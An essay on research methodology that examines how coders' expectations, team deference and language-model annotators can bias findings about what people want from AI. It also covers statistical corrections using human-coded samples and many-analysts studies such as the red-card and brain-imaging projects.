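If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a 20–0 split would occur about twice in a million tries. The first coder clearly reads these answers more generously, yet κ is the same to two decimal places as it would be for an even split. A team can easily catch this difference by publishing each coder's totals next to κ, and can then check the private notes the coders wrote before the study. If the first coder had hoped to find a demand for hard truths, and applies other codes no more generously than her colleague does, interpretive bias becomes a serious possibility.

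### Recoding the PRISM survey

Truthfulness was also the most common request in a real study of this kind. The PRISM survey asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI model and describe in two to five sentences how it should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale of the Oxford Internet Institute coded the answers, which averaged 40 words.

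One researcher read all the answers and freely labelled 400 of them. The team then had a language model build its own codebook, but the codes became too broad or repetitive as the model worked through more answers. So the team looked for an existing list. They rejected two scales that measure how people see robots and other machines because they were too narrow, and chose ValueCompass, which builds on Schwartz's theory of values.

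The codebook fit people's requests only loosely. ValueCompass includes values such as inner harmony and appreciating beauty, and ten codes in the results table have no positive mentions. People asked for short replies or a particular style of language, but the codebook had no specific code for such requests. Coelho and Hale accepted this because they were interested in broader instructions.

They also added codes for simulating a human and for seeking a relationship with the user, and redefined three others. These changes affected the findings. The older version of the coding instructions defines "influential" as "influence and inspire others". In the revised version, it covers whether the AI should stay neutral or take a position and try to influence users. With that definition, "influential" became the most rejected value, opposed by 18% of respondents. Under the older wording, coders probably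 wouldn't have counted a request for an unbiased chatbot as rejecting influence.

The revision was sensible because many people had written about bias and the original list had no good place for it. But the second coder and the AI model also used the researchers' codebook, so their agreement couldn't show whether a different codebook would have fit the answers better.

The first coder labelled all 1,500 answers, and the second labelled a 10% sample. Averaged over the codes, with more weight on the common ones, the results were:

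| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people, 10% sample | 0.49 |
| Person and AI model, same sample | 0.55 |
| First coder and AI model, all answers | 0.51 |

The difference between 0.49 and 0.55 is too small, in a sample of about 150 answers, to conclude that the model codes better than a person. Coelho and Hale also disclose that the first coder had seen the model's labels before her own full round of coding, which could have influenced her. She thinks it made her quicker to notice requests for obedience, and she is aware of no other systematic effect. The second coder never saw the model's labels, so the 0.49 figure is less exposed to this risk.

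The two human coders seem to have differed mainly because each consistently interpreted certain codes in their own way. One such code was "helpful, friendship and love", which is easy to interpret differently because some people simply asked for AI to be "helpful", and the paper mentions that word under both this code and "utility". The model applied codes more freely than the first coder and so produced higher counts, but nine of the ten most common values were the same for both. We can therefore be more confident about which values people often mentioned than about the percentages.

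The headline figure is the 49% who asked for truthfulness, but Coelho and Hale found that these people meant different things by it. Some wanted to hear all sides and judge for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some wanted facts even if unpopular or politically incorrect. A chatbot that followed the experts would please the people who wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, but it might annoy those who wanted facts even if unpopular.

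This is the study's most useful finding for anyone writing rules for a model, but it has less support than the 49%. Most of the people who asked for truthfulness didn't define it and just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". The paper doesn't count how many held each of the other views, and the κ values measure agreement on the codes, not on these finer readings. The coder writes in a positionality statement that she tends to distrust universalist claims, and the paper concludes that the apparent consensus on truthfulness is an illusion. The quoted answers do differ, so she didn't invent the disagreement, but a coder with other leanings might have stressed that most people simply wanted correct facts.

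The team could have split truthfulness into four codes and measured agreement on each, though κ would probably have fallen. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar reports that colleagues labelled parliamentary speeches about AI with up to three of 67 values. In the two languages with more than one coder, agreement was only fair on one measure and poor on the rest. Some coders chose "compassion" where others might choose "empathy". One coder declined to label seven of 20 speeches. The coders also disagreed about whose values to record. For example, a British MP who hated driving defended driverless cars against colleagues who enjoyed driving, and "independence" could describe either side.

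A shorter list would have raised agreement by hiding some of these differences. Keene points out that less nuanced codes are easier to apply consistently. A team under pressure to reach 0.8 can do so by merging "hear all sides" and "trust the experts" into "truthful", but it then loses the distinction a developer most needs.

### Different conclusions from the same codes

Analysts who find the same things in a text may still combine them into different conclusions. Armstrong et al. (1997), in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, had six researchers analyse the transcript of one focus group. The six agreed closely on the basic themes but "packaged" them differently. A single transcript can't show how common this is, but kappa would not detect it, because kappa measures agreement on labels. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, for example, two analysts could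 give every answer the same label and still disagree about whether financial independence belongs with "life" or "work", and that choice determines which of the two comes out ahead.

Coders can also agree because of the way their team works. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) gives examples from the author's own projects. In one, a senior researcher and a medical illustrator coded interviews with cancer patients together, and the illustrator often deferred, so the results mostly followed the senior researcher's reading. In another, coders would give way on one passage in return for support on a different one, and the team rarely recorded these deals.

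Deference affects the result most when the coders lean in different directions. In the invented case where the first coder said yes to all 20 disputed answers, the study will report 60% if the second coder always gives way and 50% if the first always does. Either way, κ is 0.80, and the paper will probably say that the coders resolved their differences through discussion.

Halpin recommends that coders write down their interpretations before they meet, compare codes without names attached and take turns leading the discussion. They can also appoint a devil's advocate, return to hard cases after a break and have an outsider review the log of decisions. Halpin bases the argument on these examples and on general research about conformity. Halpin didn't compare teams that used the remedies with teams that didn't, so we don't know how much coders' deference to one another changes results or how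 well the remedies work. Most of them take little effort, though, and readers can at least use a log to see who gave way.

Hiding names won't help if everyone already thinks alike. Sanders and Cuneo (2010), in *Social Reliability in Qualitative Team Research*, argue that agreement between coders also depends on a team's shared knowledge, unspoken assumptions and emotions. If everyone on a team assumes that a request for "facts" is a request for bluntness, they will agree without anyone having to give way.

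### Is agreement the right goal?

Some qualitative researchers think measuring agreement between coders is misguided. Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, recall a reviewer who told them to discuss how they had tried to avoid bias. They consider this the wrong demand for their method, reflexive thematic analysis. The analyst has no fixed codebook, spends a long time with the material and develops themes by coding and rereading it. In this method, her own perspective is a resource, because meaning depends on context and she always helps to create that meaning. Two analysts with different backgrounds should therefore notice different things, and forcing them to agree would discard some of what they noticed.

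Braun and Clarke's objection rests partly on their idea of a theme as a meaning that several answers share. "People want to judge the evidence for themselves" is closer to a theme than "truthfulness", which is only a topic that people raised. They doubt that researchers can come up with many such themes before analysing the data, so they expect a codebook written in advance to produce mostly summaries of topics. They distinguish their own method from "coding reliability" approaches, which aim for consistent labels, and want reviewers to judge each approach by its own standards, so they don't object to reliability statistics in every study.

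In a 2020 article, Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe argue that reliability checks make coding more systematic and easier for outsiders to follow, and that comparing labels can make a team more reflexive. Two coders who disagree about how to code "talk him out of it" have to explain their assumptions, which a coder working alone might never do. *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* used agreement statistics in this way, only to guide coding decisions and start discussions.

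The invented case supports a common criticism described in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, that reliability statistics put too much weight on coders' learned ability to apply codes and too little on whether the codes identify what the researchers set out to study. The two coders had a κ of 0.80 and still overstated the demand for hard truths by 25 points. But a single analyst could have made the same mistake, and without a second coder nobody would have noticed her individual bias either. Braun and Clarke might answer that there is no single correct reading for her to miss. That is reasonable for a theme about how people think of truth, but harder to accept for a label that says what a particular person wants, since that person can tell the researchers it's wrong.

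### Labels that will train a model

How a developer will use the findings partly determines which side has the better case. If it trains a model on the coded answers, consistency matters a great deal. Keene notes that a wrong code often does little harm in a qualitative study, because researchers reread the passages and reconsider. When codes become variables for later calculations, multiple coders help reduce error. Training data is much closer to the second situation. Halpin likewise thinks agreement statistics are appropriate when people outside the original team must be able to apply the codebook, and the same reasoning covers an AI model that labels new answers.

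Coding errors can cancel out in a percentage and still leave wrong labels in training data. Suppose two coders each label the same 200 people and find 60 who want hard truths, but agree on only 30 of them. Both report 30%, which happens to be right, although κ is just 0.29. A developer could use that percentage, which is right by luck, but many of the individual labels would be wrong.

A developer might try to clean the data by keeping only the answers on which the coders agree. In the main example, this leaves 180 answers, of which 100, or 56%, have the label "wants the truth even when it is upsetting". At most 60 of the 180 people would accept that label. The filter removes the doubtful cases but keeps the mistake the coders share, so the model learns that mistake from data that look unusually clean.

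If the developer instead wants to write a principle, reflexive analysis is more useful. An analyst who has thought hard about why people ask for truth could explain when a chatbot should cite experts and when it should set out several views. Coelho and Hale doubt that a single reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training, could capture what the 49% want when they define truthfulness so differently. A higher κ for "truthful" wouldn't solve this. But a principle based on one person's interpretation could set the default for millions of users. The developer should at least say whose interpretation it is, and ask someone with different expectations to write a second principle from the same answers.

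Either use calls for a check with participants. In the invented study, the researchers could ask 40 of the 100 people whom both coders labelled "yes" whether the label fits. On average, no more than 24 would truly accept it. Even if 30% of the others said yes out of politeness, about 11 would still reject the label, although the coders had agreed on it every time.

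## Testing whether coders' beliefs steer the coding

Asking participants whether a label fits can show that coders misread them, but not that the coders' beliefs caused the misreading. A more direct test is to change what coders believe about a passage without changing the passage. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, did this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed every sign of which party wrote each statement, then randomly assigned it a party name or none. One coder might read that "We Greens" stand for a modern and objective immigration policy, while another read the same sentence attributed to the far-right Freedom Party or to no party. Ten coders each judged all 200 statements as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

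The party names changed the codes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, reproduce the estimates, in which the Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more favourable code by about 2.6 and the Freedom Party's name cut them by about half. For a statement that had an even chance of a positive code without a party name, this works out at 72% with the Greens' name and 32% with the Freedom Party's. The names of the two parties nearer the centre made no clear difference. (The abstract of the original article has the Freedom Party result the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

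Each coder saw a randomly assigned party name, so the names must have caused the difference. The results also suggest that coders relied on the names mostly when a statement was ambiguous. In an ordinary study, everyone who codes a statement sees the same party name. If they all associate the Freedom Party with hostility to immigration, their coding will be biased in the same direction, and their agreement will look excellent.

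It is less clear that the coders were wrong. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be kind or threatening depending on who says it. A coder who knows the party may understand the sentence better. But if a study is about what a group wants, and coders fill gaps with what they think its members want, the results will partly reflect the coders' stereotypes. The experiment had only ten coders and one topic. It tested the effect of coders' beliefs about the parties, not of their hopes for what the manifestos would say.

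### Annotators' attitudes and their labels

Coders' own attitudes are harder to study because nobody can assign them at random. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured them instead in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, then asked the raters about their own politics and beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

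People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53), while those who valued the freedom to offend (−0.47) and conservatives (−0.44) rated them as less racist. For posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings was only 0.09, so the scale accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

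A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, was closer to how companies collect training data. Racist beliefs again went with lower ratings of prejudiced posts, but political leaning was no longer clearly linked to the ratings.

Some of the first study's correlations may be large because it measured nearly the same thing twice. The scale covers the denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with the post will probably score high on the scale and see nothing racist in the post. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the ratings could have influenced the answers. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for people's own perceptions, without defining racism. A detailed codebook would limit how much coders' attitudes affect their ratings, though the party-name experiment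 suggests that some effect would remain.

There is less evidence about coding values. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, had a language model predict how individual people would label the values in a text. Its predictions were better when it had examples of how the same person had labelled sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics than when it had no information about the person. The study was small and didn't test whether people found the values they hoped to find, but it does suggest that a coder's way of reading carries over from one task to another.

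### Tests a team can run on its own coders

A team can start by having someone who does none of the coding remove names, countries, jobs and anything else that identifies a participant's group, and keep these details in a separate file. Some answers will make less sense without this information. Coders can label those first without it and then with it, and log every code they change.

To test whether hiding the country matters, the team can leave it visible on a random half of the answers. It should then compare the codes separately for each country. In the Austrian experiment, one party's name raised the codes and another's lowered them, so an average over all the parties would have hidden most of the effect.

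The next test needs coders with opposing expectations, so the team asks applicants to predict the result before they see any data, then hires some from each end of the range of predictions. Sap and colleagues did something similar in their second study, where two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post.

Suppose 200 people describe how an AI agent should handle their email, and one code is "wants the agent to ask before acting". Two coders expect this wish to be common and two expect it to be rare. All four label every answer:

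| | Expected it to be common | Expected it to be rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 100 | 70 |
| Coders disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Both coders say no | 80 | 110 |
| Each coder's share of "yes" | 55% | 40% |
| κ within the pair | 0.80 | 0.79 |

A team that hired only the first pair would report 55%, and one that hired only the second would report 40%. Both could cite a κ of about 0.8. Even a mixed pair could reach a κ of 0.61, so a team should also compare the coders' totals.

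The 15-point gap could still come from the first pair's habit of applying codes generously. The team can check this with a code that nobody has expectations about, such as "mentions a colleague". If the first pair applies that code more often too, habit explains at least part of the gap.

Four coders are also too few to link the gap to their expectations with any confidence. Even if expectations had no effect, the two coders who predicted a high figure would have a one-in-six chance of producing the two highest totals. With eight coders, four of whom predicted a high figure, the chance that those four produce the four highest totals falls to 1 in 70. Each coder can label just a share of the answers, as long as the team divides them at random.

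A gap between the groups doesn't show which group is right. To find out, the team needs some answers whose meaning it knows. It can ask people outside the study to answer the same question and, after writing, to choose the code that fits what they meant or "none of these". The team then mixes these answers in with the real ones, and the coders label them all without knowing which are planted.

Suppose the team plants 240 answers, and 72 of the people who wrote them (30%) say they want the agent to ask first. The coders label 120 of the answers (50%) that way, wrongly adding 56 and missing 8. They therefore overstate the wish by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and this is the team's estimate of the shared bias S. The team can also split the 56 false labels by what each coder expected, to see whether coders who predicted a high figure produced more of them.

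Planted answers work only if they resemble the real ones. People who have seen the codebook will write answers that are easy to code, so the writers should see it only after they finish. It may be better to use participants' real answers. On the survey's last page, the team can ask a random subset of participants which code comes closest to what they meant, and keep their choices from the coders.

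### Language models as coders

Teams increasingly use language models for coding, as Anthropic did when it had Claude sort its 80,508 interviews. Models have no professional stake in the result, but they do respond to cues about the speaker. Vallejo Vera and Driggers reran the Austrian experiment on two versions of ChatGPT and two of Meta's Llama. Averaged over the four models, the Greens' name raised the share of positive codes by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9. Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the two parties nearer the centre. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect. On a second set of statements, mostly about less divisive issues, party names had no consistent effect.

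A speaker's country can act as a cue too. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. All four gave the same statements lower ratings when they were attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. The reason it gave was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Rating agreement is a different task from coding, but a model could easily read views it associates with Chinese people into an ambiguous interview. Teams should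 hide the speaker's country from models as well as from human coders.

Running a model several times does little to reveal such a tilt, because every run shares the model's biases. Researchers also usually set models to give their most likely answer, which removes most of the noise between runs. In the Austrian study, each of the four models labelled the statements ten times. The runs mostly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's α near or above 0.8, and the Llama runs were almost identical. Agreement with the human coders was only 0.43 to 0.56.

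Different models can share errors too, because companies train them on much of the same text and then reward similar kinds of reply. Suppose three models each give the wrong yes-or-no code to 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of answers, and about 1.5% of their unanimous codes will be wrong. If all three instead share half of their errors and the rest are independent, each model is as accurate as before, but about 14% of their unanimous codes will be wrong.

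Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a shared error of this kind. Three small open models coded 280 tweets about abortion. Human coders had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed, but the models labelled 28%, 44% and 44% that way, partly because they labelled too many as neutral. The models' average of 39% is nearly 29 points too low. Kotte tried four prompts with each model, and the best result was still almost 14 points too low.

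On hate speech, by contrast, the same models labelled 43%, 75% and 71% of the tweets hateful, so a team that compared them would at least have known that something was wrong. Human coders labelled 43% hateful. Even the model that matched that figure missed nearly a third of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled about as many others hateful. These models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes, but a team can't tell whether they do from the models' agreement alone.

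### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Julian Ashwin, Aditya Chhabra and Vijayendra Rao warned fairly early about using models to analyze interviews, in their 2025 article *Using large language models for qualitative analysis can introduce serious bias*. Later that year, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model coding leads to wrong conclusions.

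They took 37 coding tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economics than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. The models did not lead to fewer wrong conclusions on tasks where the human coders agreed more.

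An analyst who expects a certain result can often find a model and prompt that produce it. Where the human labels showed no difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68% of cases. With only the seven best models to choose from, an analyst could still have produced a false difference 70% of the time. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a researcher who tries five prompts and keeps the one whose labels "look right" is choosing a coder that fits her expectations. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

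The models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier. In their data, more capable models led to fewer wrong conclusions, so the 31% is probably too high for current ones. But later work suggests that accuracy alone won't solve the problem. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated coders who looked for side effects in patients' records. The true drug effect was 1.0. One coder was 85% accurate and made mistakes at random, which produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was about 94% accurate, but its estimate was further off, at 0.37, because it missed side effects mainly among patients who took the drug.

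The same thing could happen in value elicitation. If people in one country tend to hint at what they want and a model misses hints, a difference between countries in how people express themselves will look like a difference in values.

Yang and Wang also rescored pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human graders and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with eight models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one. All eight estimates were too low to match it, so averaging them would not have closed the gap. In a second study, on Russian state television, labels from some models supported the original finding and labels from others reversed it. Both comparisons assume that the human labels were right.

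A team also has to make sure it can repeat its own coding. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that companies may change a model without announcing it and withdraw older versions. If the team saves every label with the date and the exact prompt, others can at least check the analysis.

### Correcting a model with a human-coded sample

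Researchers can correct a model's results without knowing why it makes mistakes. They need people to code a random sample of the same answers. Egami and colleagues call their version of this method design-based supervised learning, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call theirs prediction-powered inference. For a simple percentage, both rest on the same calculation:

corrected share = model's share in all answers + (human share − model's share in the sample)

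Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers and wants to know how many people want an agent to ask before acting.

1. The model labels all 10,000 answers and says yes to 5,200, or 52%.
2. A computer picks 500 answers at random, and human coders label them without seeing the model's labels.
3. The humans say yes to 200 of the 500, or 40%. The model had said yes to 250 of the same answers, or 50%. It alone said yes to 60, and the humans alone said yes to 10.
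4. The model therefore overcounts by 10 points in the sample. Taking 10 points off its overall figure gives 42%.

The margin of error on the 42% is about 3 points. With the 500 human codes alone, it would be about 4 points. Adding the model's labels therefore gives about the same precision as roughly 900 human-coded answers. This gain depends on how well the model agrees with the human coders. If it had disagreed with them on 140 of the 500 answers instead of 70, in the same proportions, the corrected figure would be no more precise than one based on the human codes alone.

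To compare groups, such as daily users and non-users, researchers need a corrected value for each answer. Design-based supervised learning provides one:

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of selection

The last part applies only to answers that a human coded. Here the chance of selection is 500 out of 10,000, or 0.05, so each human-coded answer represents 20. If the model's label is yes (1) and the human's is no (0), the corrected value is 1 − 1/0.05, or −19. If the model's label is no and the human's is yes, it is 20. The model's label stays the same where the two agree or where no human coded the answer. Such values make no sense for any one person, but their average is again 42%, and researchers can use them in a regression as they would ordinary labels. The method works however biased the model is, as long as the researchers know each answer's chance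 of selection and it is never zero, so they can't just pick the answers that look interesting.

Baumann and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on their 37 tasks. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false differences in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. The corrections reduced this rate substantially, and one reached the conventional 5% with 100 human labels. But they also increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used a model. A developer who can get 1,000 human labels may not need the model's labels for the headline figure.

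All these methods treat the human codes as the truth. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, where they also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. If the human coders in the example overcount by 10 points, the correct figure is 32%, but the method will still give 42%, with a margin of about 3 points, because it replaces the model's bias with the coders'.

The team can reveal that tilt by having coders with opposing expectations label the same 500 answers separately. If one group finds 47% and the other 33%, the corrected figures are 49% and 35%, and the team should publish both. Or, instead of using coders, it can ask the 500 participants what they meant. If 150 of them (30%) say they wanted the agent to ask first, the correction lowers the model's 52% to 32%. This depends on nearly all of them replying, because people who answer a second question may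 want different things from those who don't.

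## Giving the same data to many independent analysts

Comparing coders tests only one stage of a study. In a many-analysts study, independent teams answer the same question from the same data, and the organisers compare what the teams report. This comparison also covers the choices of the statistician and the drafter.

The organisers start with one question and one dataset. They recruit teams, ask each one what result it expects, and only then release the data. The teams work separately, and each submits its result with a full account of how it got there. Other analysts rate each team's methods without seeing its result, so they can't mark down a method because they dislike the answer. The organisers then convert the results to a common scale and check whether differences between them are related to the teams' expertise, methods or expectations.

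### Choices that limit what the comparison can show

It matters which teams are recruited, because comparing their results can't reveal a bias they all share. For example, thirty teams from one AI company's staff may all think chatbots refuse too often.

A vague question can also make the teams' results differ. Suppose the teams receive 200 answers about how an AI agent should handle people's email. If the organisers ask "How much control do people want?", one team may report how many people want to approve every message, and another how many want an off switch. The two figures would differ even if both teams read every answer identically. An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to measure. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) fixed its estimand in advance to avoid this problem.

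Organisers can also specify too much. If they give every team the same codebook, any bias in it affects every team's results. For data about people's values, a reasonable compromise is to specify the quantity to estimate ("the share of these 200 people who want the agent to ask before it sends a message") and let each team decide which answers express that wish.

The teams also have to work separately until they submit, or they may defer to one another and bargain as the coders in Halpin's projects did.

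### Referees and red cards

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked teams of analysts whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players, 3,147 referees and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people who didn't know the research question had already rated the players' skin tone from photographs, so the teams didn't have to decide how to measure it. Each team chose a statistical model and which other facts to hold constant, such as a player's position or league.

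Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in all, completed the project, using 21 different sets of control variables. Each team's result was an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and more red cards, and nine found no significant link in either direction.

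The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The highest estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. Most teams found that darker-skinned players received somewhat more red cards, and the teams disagreed mainly about whether the evidence was strong enough to say so. Still, anyone who hired only one of these teams would have had almost a one-in-three chance of hearing that there was no clear link.

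After the first round, the teams read comments on one another's methods and could revise their own. If this had any effect, it should have brought their results closer together.

### Brain scans and group meetings

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) did more to keep their teams independent. Every team member signed an agreement not to discuss results until the study ended. Seventy teams received brain scans of 108 people, taken while they accepted or refused gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions and reported whether the data supported each one.

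No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams found support in the data, while for each of three others about 94% did not. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% found support. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

The teams' intermediate results agreed more closely than their verdicts. Each team had mapped how strongly every part of the brain responded, and for every hypothesis a large group of teams had similar maps. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. Teams in a value study could likewise all find that between 46% and 53% of people want something, then disagree about whether "most people" want it. Organisers should therefore collect the numbers as well as the verdicts.

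In both projects, the organisers had fixed the main measures or hypotheses quite tightly. Schweinsberg and colleagues (2021), in *Same data, different conclusions*, let analysts choose the measures as well. The analysts tested two hypotheses about how scientists' gender and professional status affect how much they talk in group meetings. They could define status by job title, the ranking of a scientist's institution or how often others cited the scientist's work. The final sample contained 29 analyses, some of which found significant effects in opposite directions. Differences in the results came from the choice of measures as well as from the statistical models.

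Value elicitation is probably most like the project on meetings. Deciding what counts as "wanting control" is much the same problem as defining status, and the analyst may also need to interpret each sentence.

### One hundred published studies

Organisers may have picked these topics because they expected disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust ordinary findings are, using a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, balanced across fields. At least five analysts were given one claim from each study and the original data. In total, 457 analysts working alone carried out 504 reanalyses.

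Each analyst had two tasks. The first was to reach a single conclusion about the claim, using whatever analysis they thought best. The second was to produce one statistic that the organisers could compare with the published one, sometimes with instructions about which data to use.

In the first task, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst supported the original conclusion. Effect sizes matched less often, with 34% of the reanalyses within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect and 57% within 0.20.

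Some claims held up much better than others. All five analysts agreed with 34% of the claims, but they would have agreed with only about 22% if each had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with each claim. Nearly half of the claims from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. Most value elicitation studies are observational, and open-ended answers require analysts to make choices that a table of numbers doesn't.

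The analysts had read the original articles, which may have drawn some of them towards the published methods. Others may have wanted to find something new. Aczel and colleagues showed them the articles anyway because many papers don't state their hypotheses clearly enough for someone to test without the full text.

### Whether analysts lean towards their priors

Analysts can get very different results from the same data without being biased towards what they expect or hope to find. To tell whether such bias contributed to the differences, organisers need to know each team's prior views and have enough teams to detect a correlation between those views and the results.

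Silberzahn and colleagues asked team leaders four times how likely they thought it was that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players:

| When leaders stated their belief | Correlation with their team's result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving the data | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.49 |
| On submitting their first analysis | −0.20 | −0.53 to 0.19 |
| On submitting their final analysis | 0.43 | 0.07 to 0.69 |
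| After discussing everyone's results | 0.41 | 0.04 to 0.68 |

Only the beliefs stated before anyone received the data can be used to test for the influence of priors. The later correlations may have arisen because leaders learned from their own results. If the organisers had asked only at the end, they could have mistaken this learning for bias.

Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that their findings fit learning from evidence better than a tendency to confirm expectations. The comparison is fair, but the interval around 0.14 is wide enough to include a fairly strong tendency. They also correlated leaders' initial beliefs with the lower end of each team's 95% interval, which determines whether the team can report a significant link. The correlation was 0.29, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.60.

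The number of teams needed for a reliable test depends on the size of the true correlation, r. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The function arctanh puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of teams. For a correlation of 0.3, arctanh(r) is about 0.31, and the formula gives 85 teams. The same method gives the following:

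| True correlation | Teams needed for an 80% chance | Chance of detection with 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 18% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between teams' priors and their results could separate those results by several percentage points. Suppose the results in a value study have a standard deviation of 6 points. A team whose prior is one standard deviation above average would report a figure about 1.8 points above average, and a team whose prior is one standard deviation below would report one about 1.8 points below, a gap of 3.6 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be 6 points. The referee project had a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 but would have missed one of 0.3 about two times in three.

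The other projects provide even less evidence about priors. With 70 teams, the brain-imaging project could have reliably detected a correlation of about 0.33 if it had paired numerical results with expectations recorded beforehand. But the teams rated their confidence only when they submitted their results. The organisers also ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on how many teams had supported each hypothesis. These markets opened after the teams had submitted, and team members generally bet in line with their own findings.

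In the project on group meetings, the 29 analyses covered two hypotheses, so a test of either one could reliably detect only correlations above 0.5. The Many-Analysts Religion Project had about 100 teams, enough to detect a correlation of 0.28, and found no tendency for teams' results to lean towards their expectations.

Aczel and colleagues had by far the most analysts, although only about five examined each claim. If they had recorded everyone's expectations, they could have compared each analyst with the others who examined the same claim and pooled the differences. About 500 reanalyses would have been enough to detect a correlation of roughly 0.14. Instead, the article compares results by the analysts' expertise and familiarity with the original study.

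The published effects averaged 0.73 standard deviations and the reanalysed ones 0.49, which hints that the original researchers may have favoured choices that made their effects larger, or that the reanalysts may have favoured choices that made them smaller. Selection could also produce this gap, even if no analyst hoped for a particular result, because the organisers chose claims with statistically significant results. An analysis that happens to give a large effect is more likely to be significant, and other analyses of the same data will then tend to give smaller effects.

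The range of analysts' expectations matters as much as the number of teams. Suppose the correlation would be 0.5 among analysts with a wide range of expectations. If the organisers recruit people whose expectations vary only half as much, the correlation falls to about 0.28 and they need 100 teams instead of 29. If they instead recruit mostly from the two ends of the range, so that expectations vary one and a half times as much as usual, a correlation of 0.3 rises to about 0.43 and they need 41 teams instead of 85.

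A topic that analysts have political commitments about, such as immigration, should also give a stronger test than red cards. Silberzahn and colleagues asked team leaders what they thought was likely, and few of the leaders probably cared about the answer as much as a developer's employees care about whether the public likes their product.

### Vague questions and poor analyses

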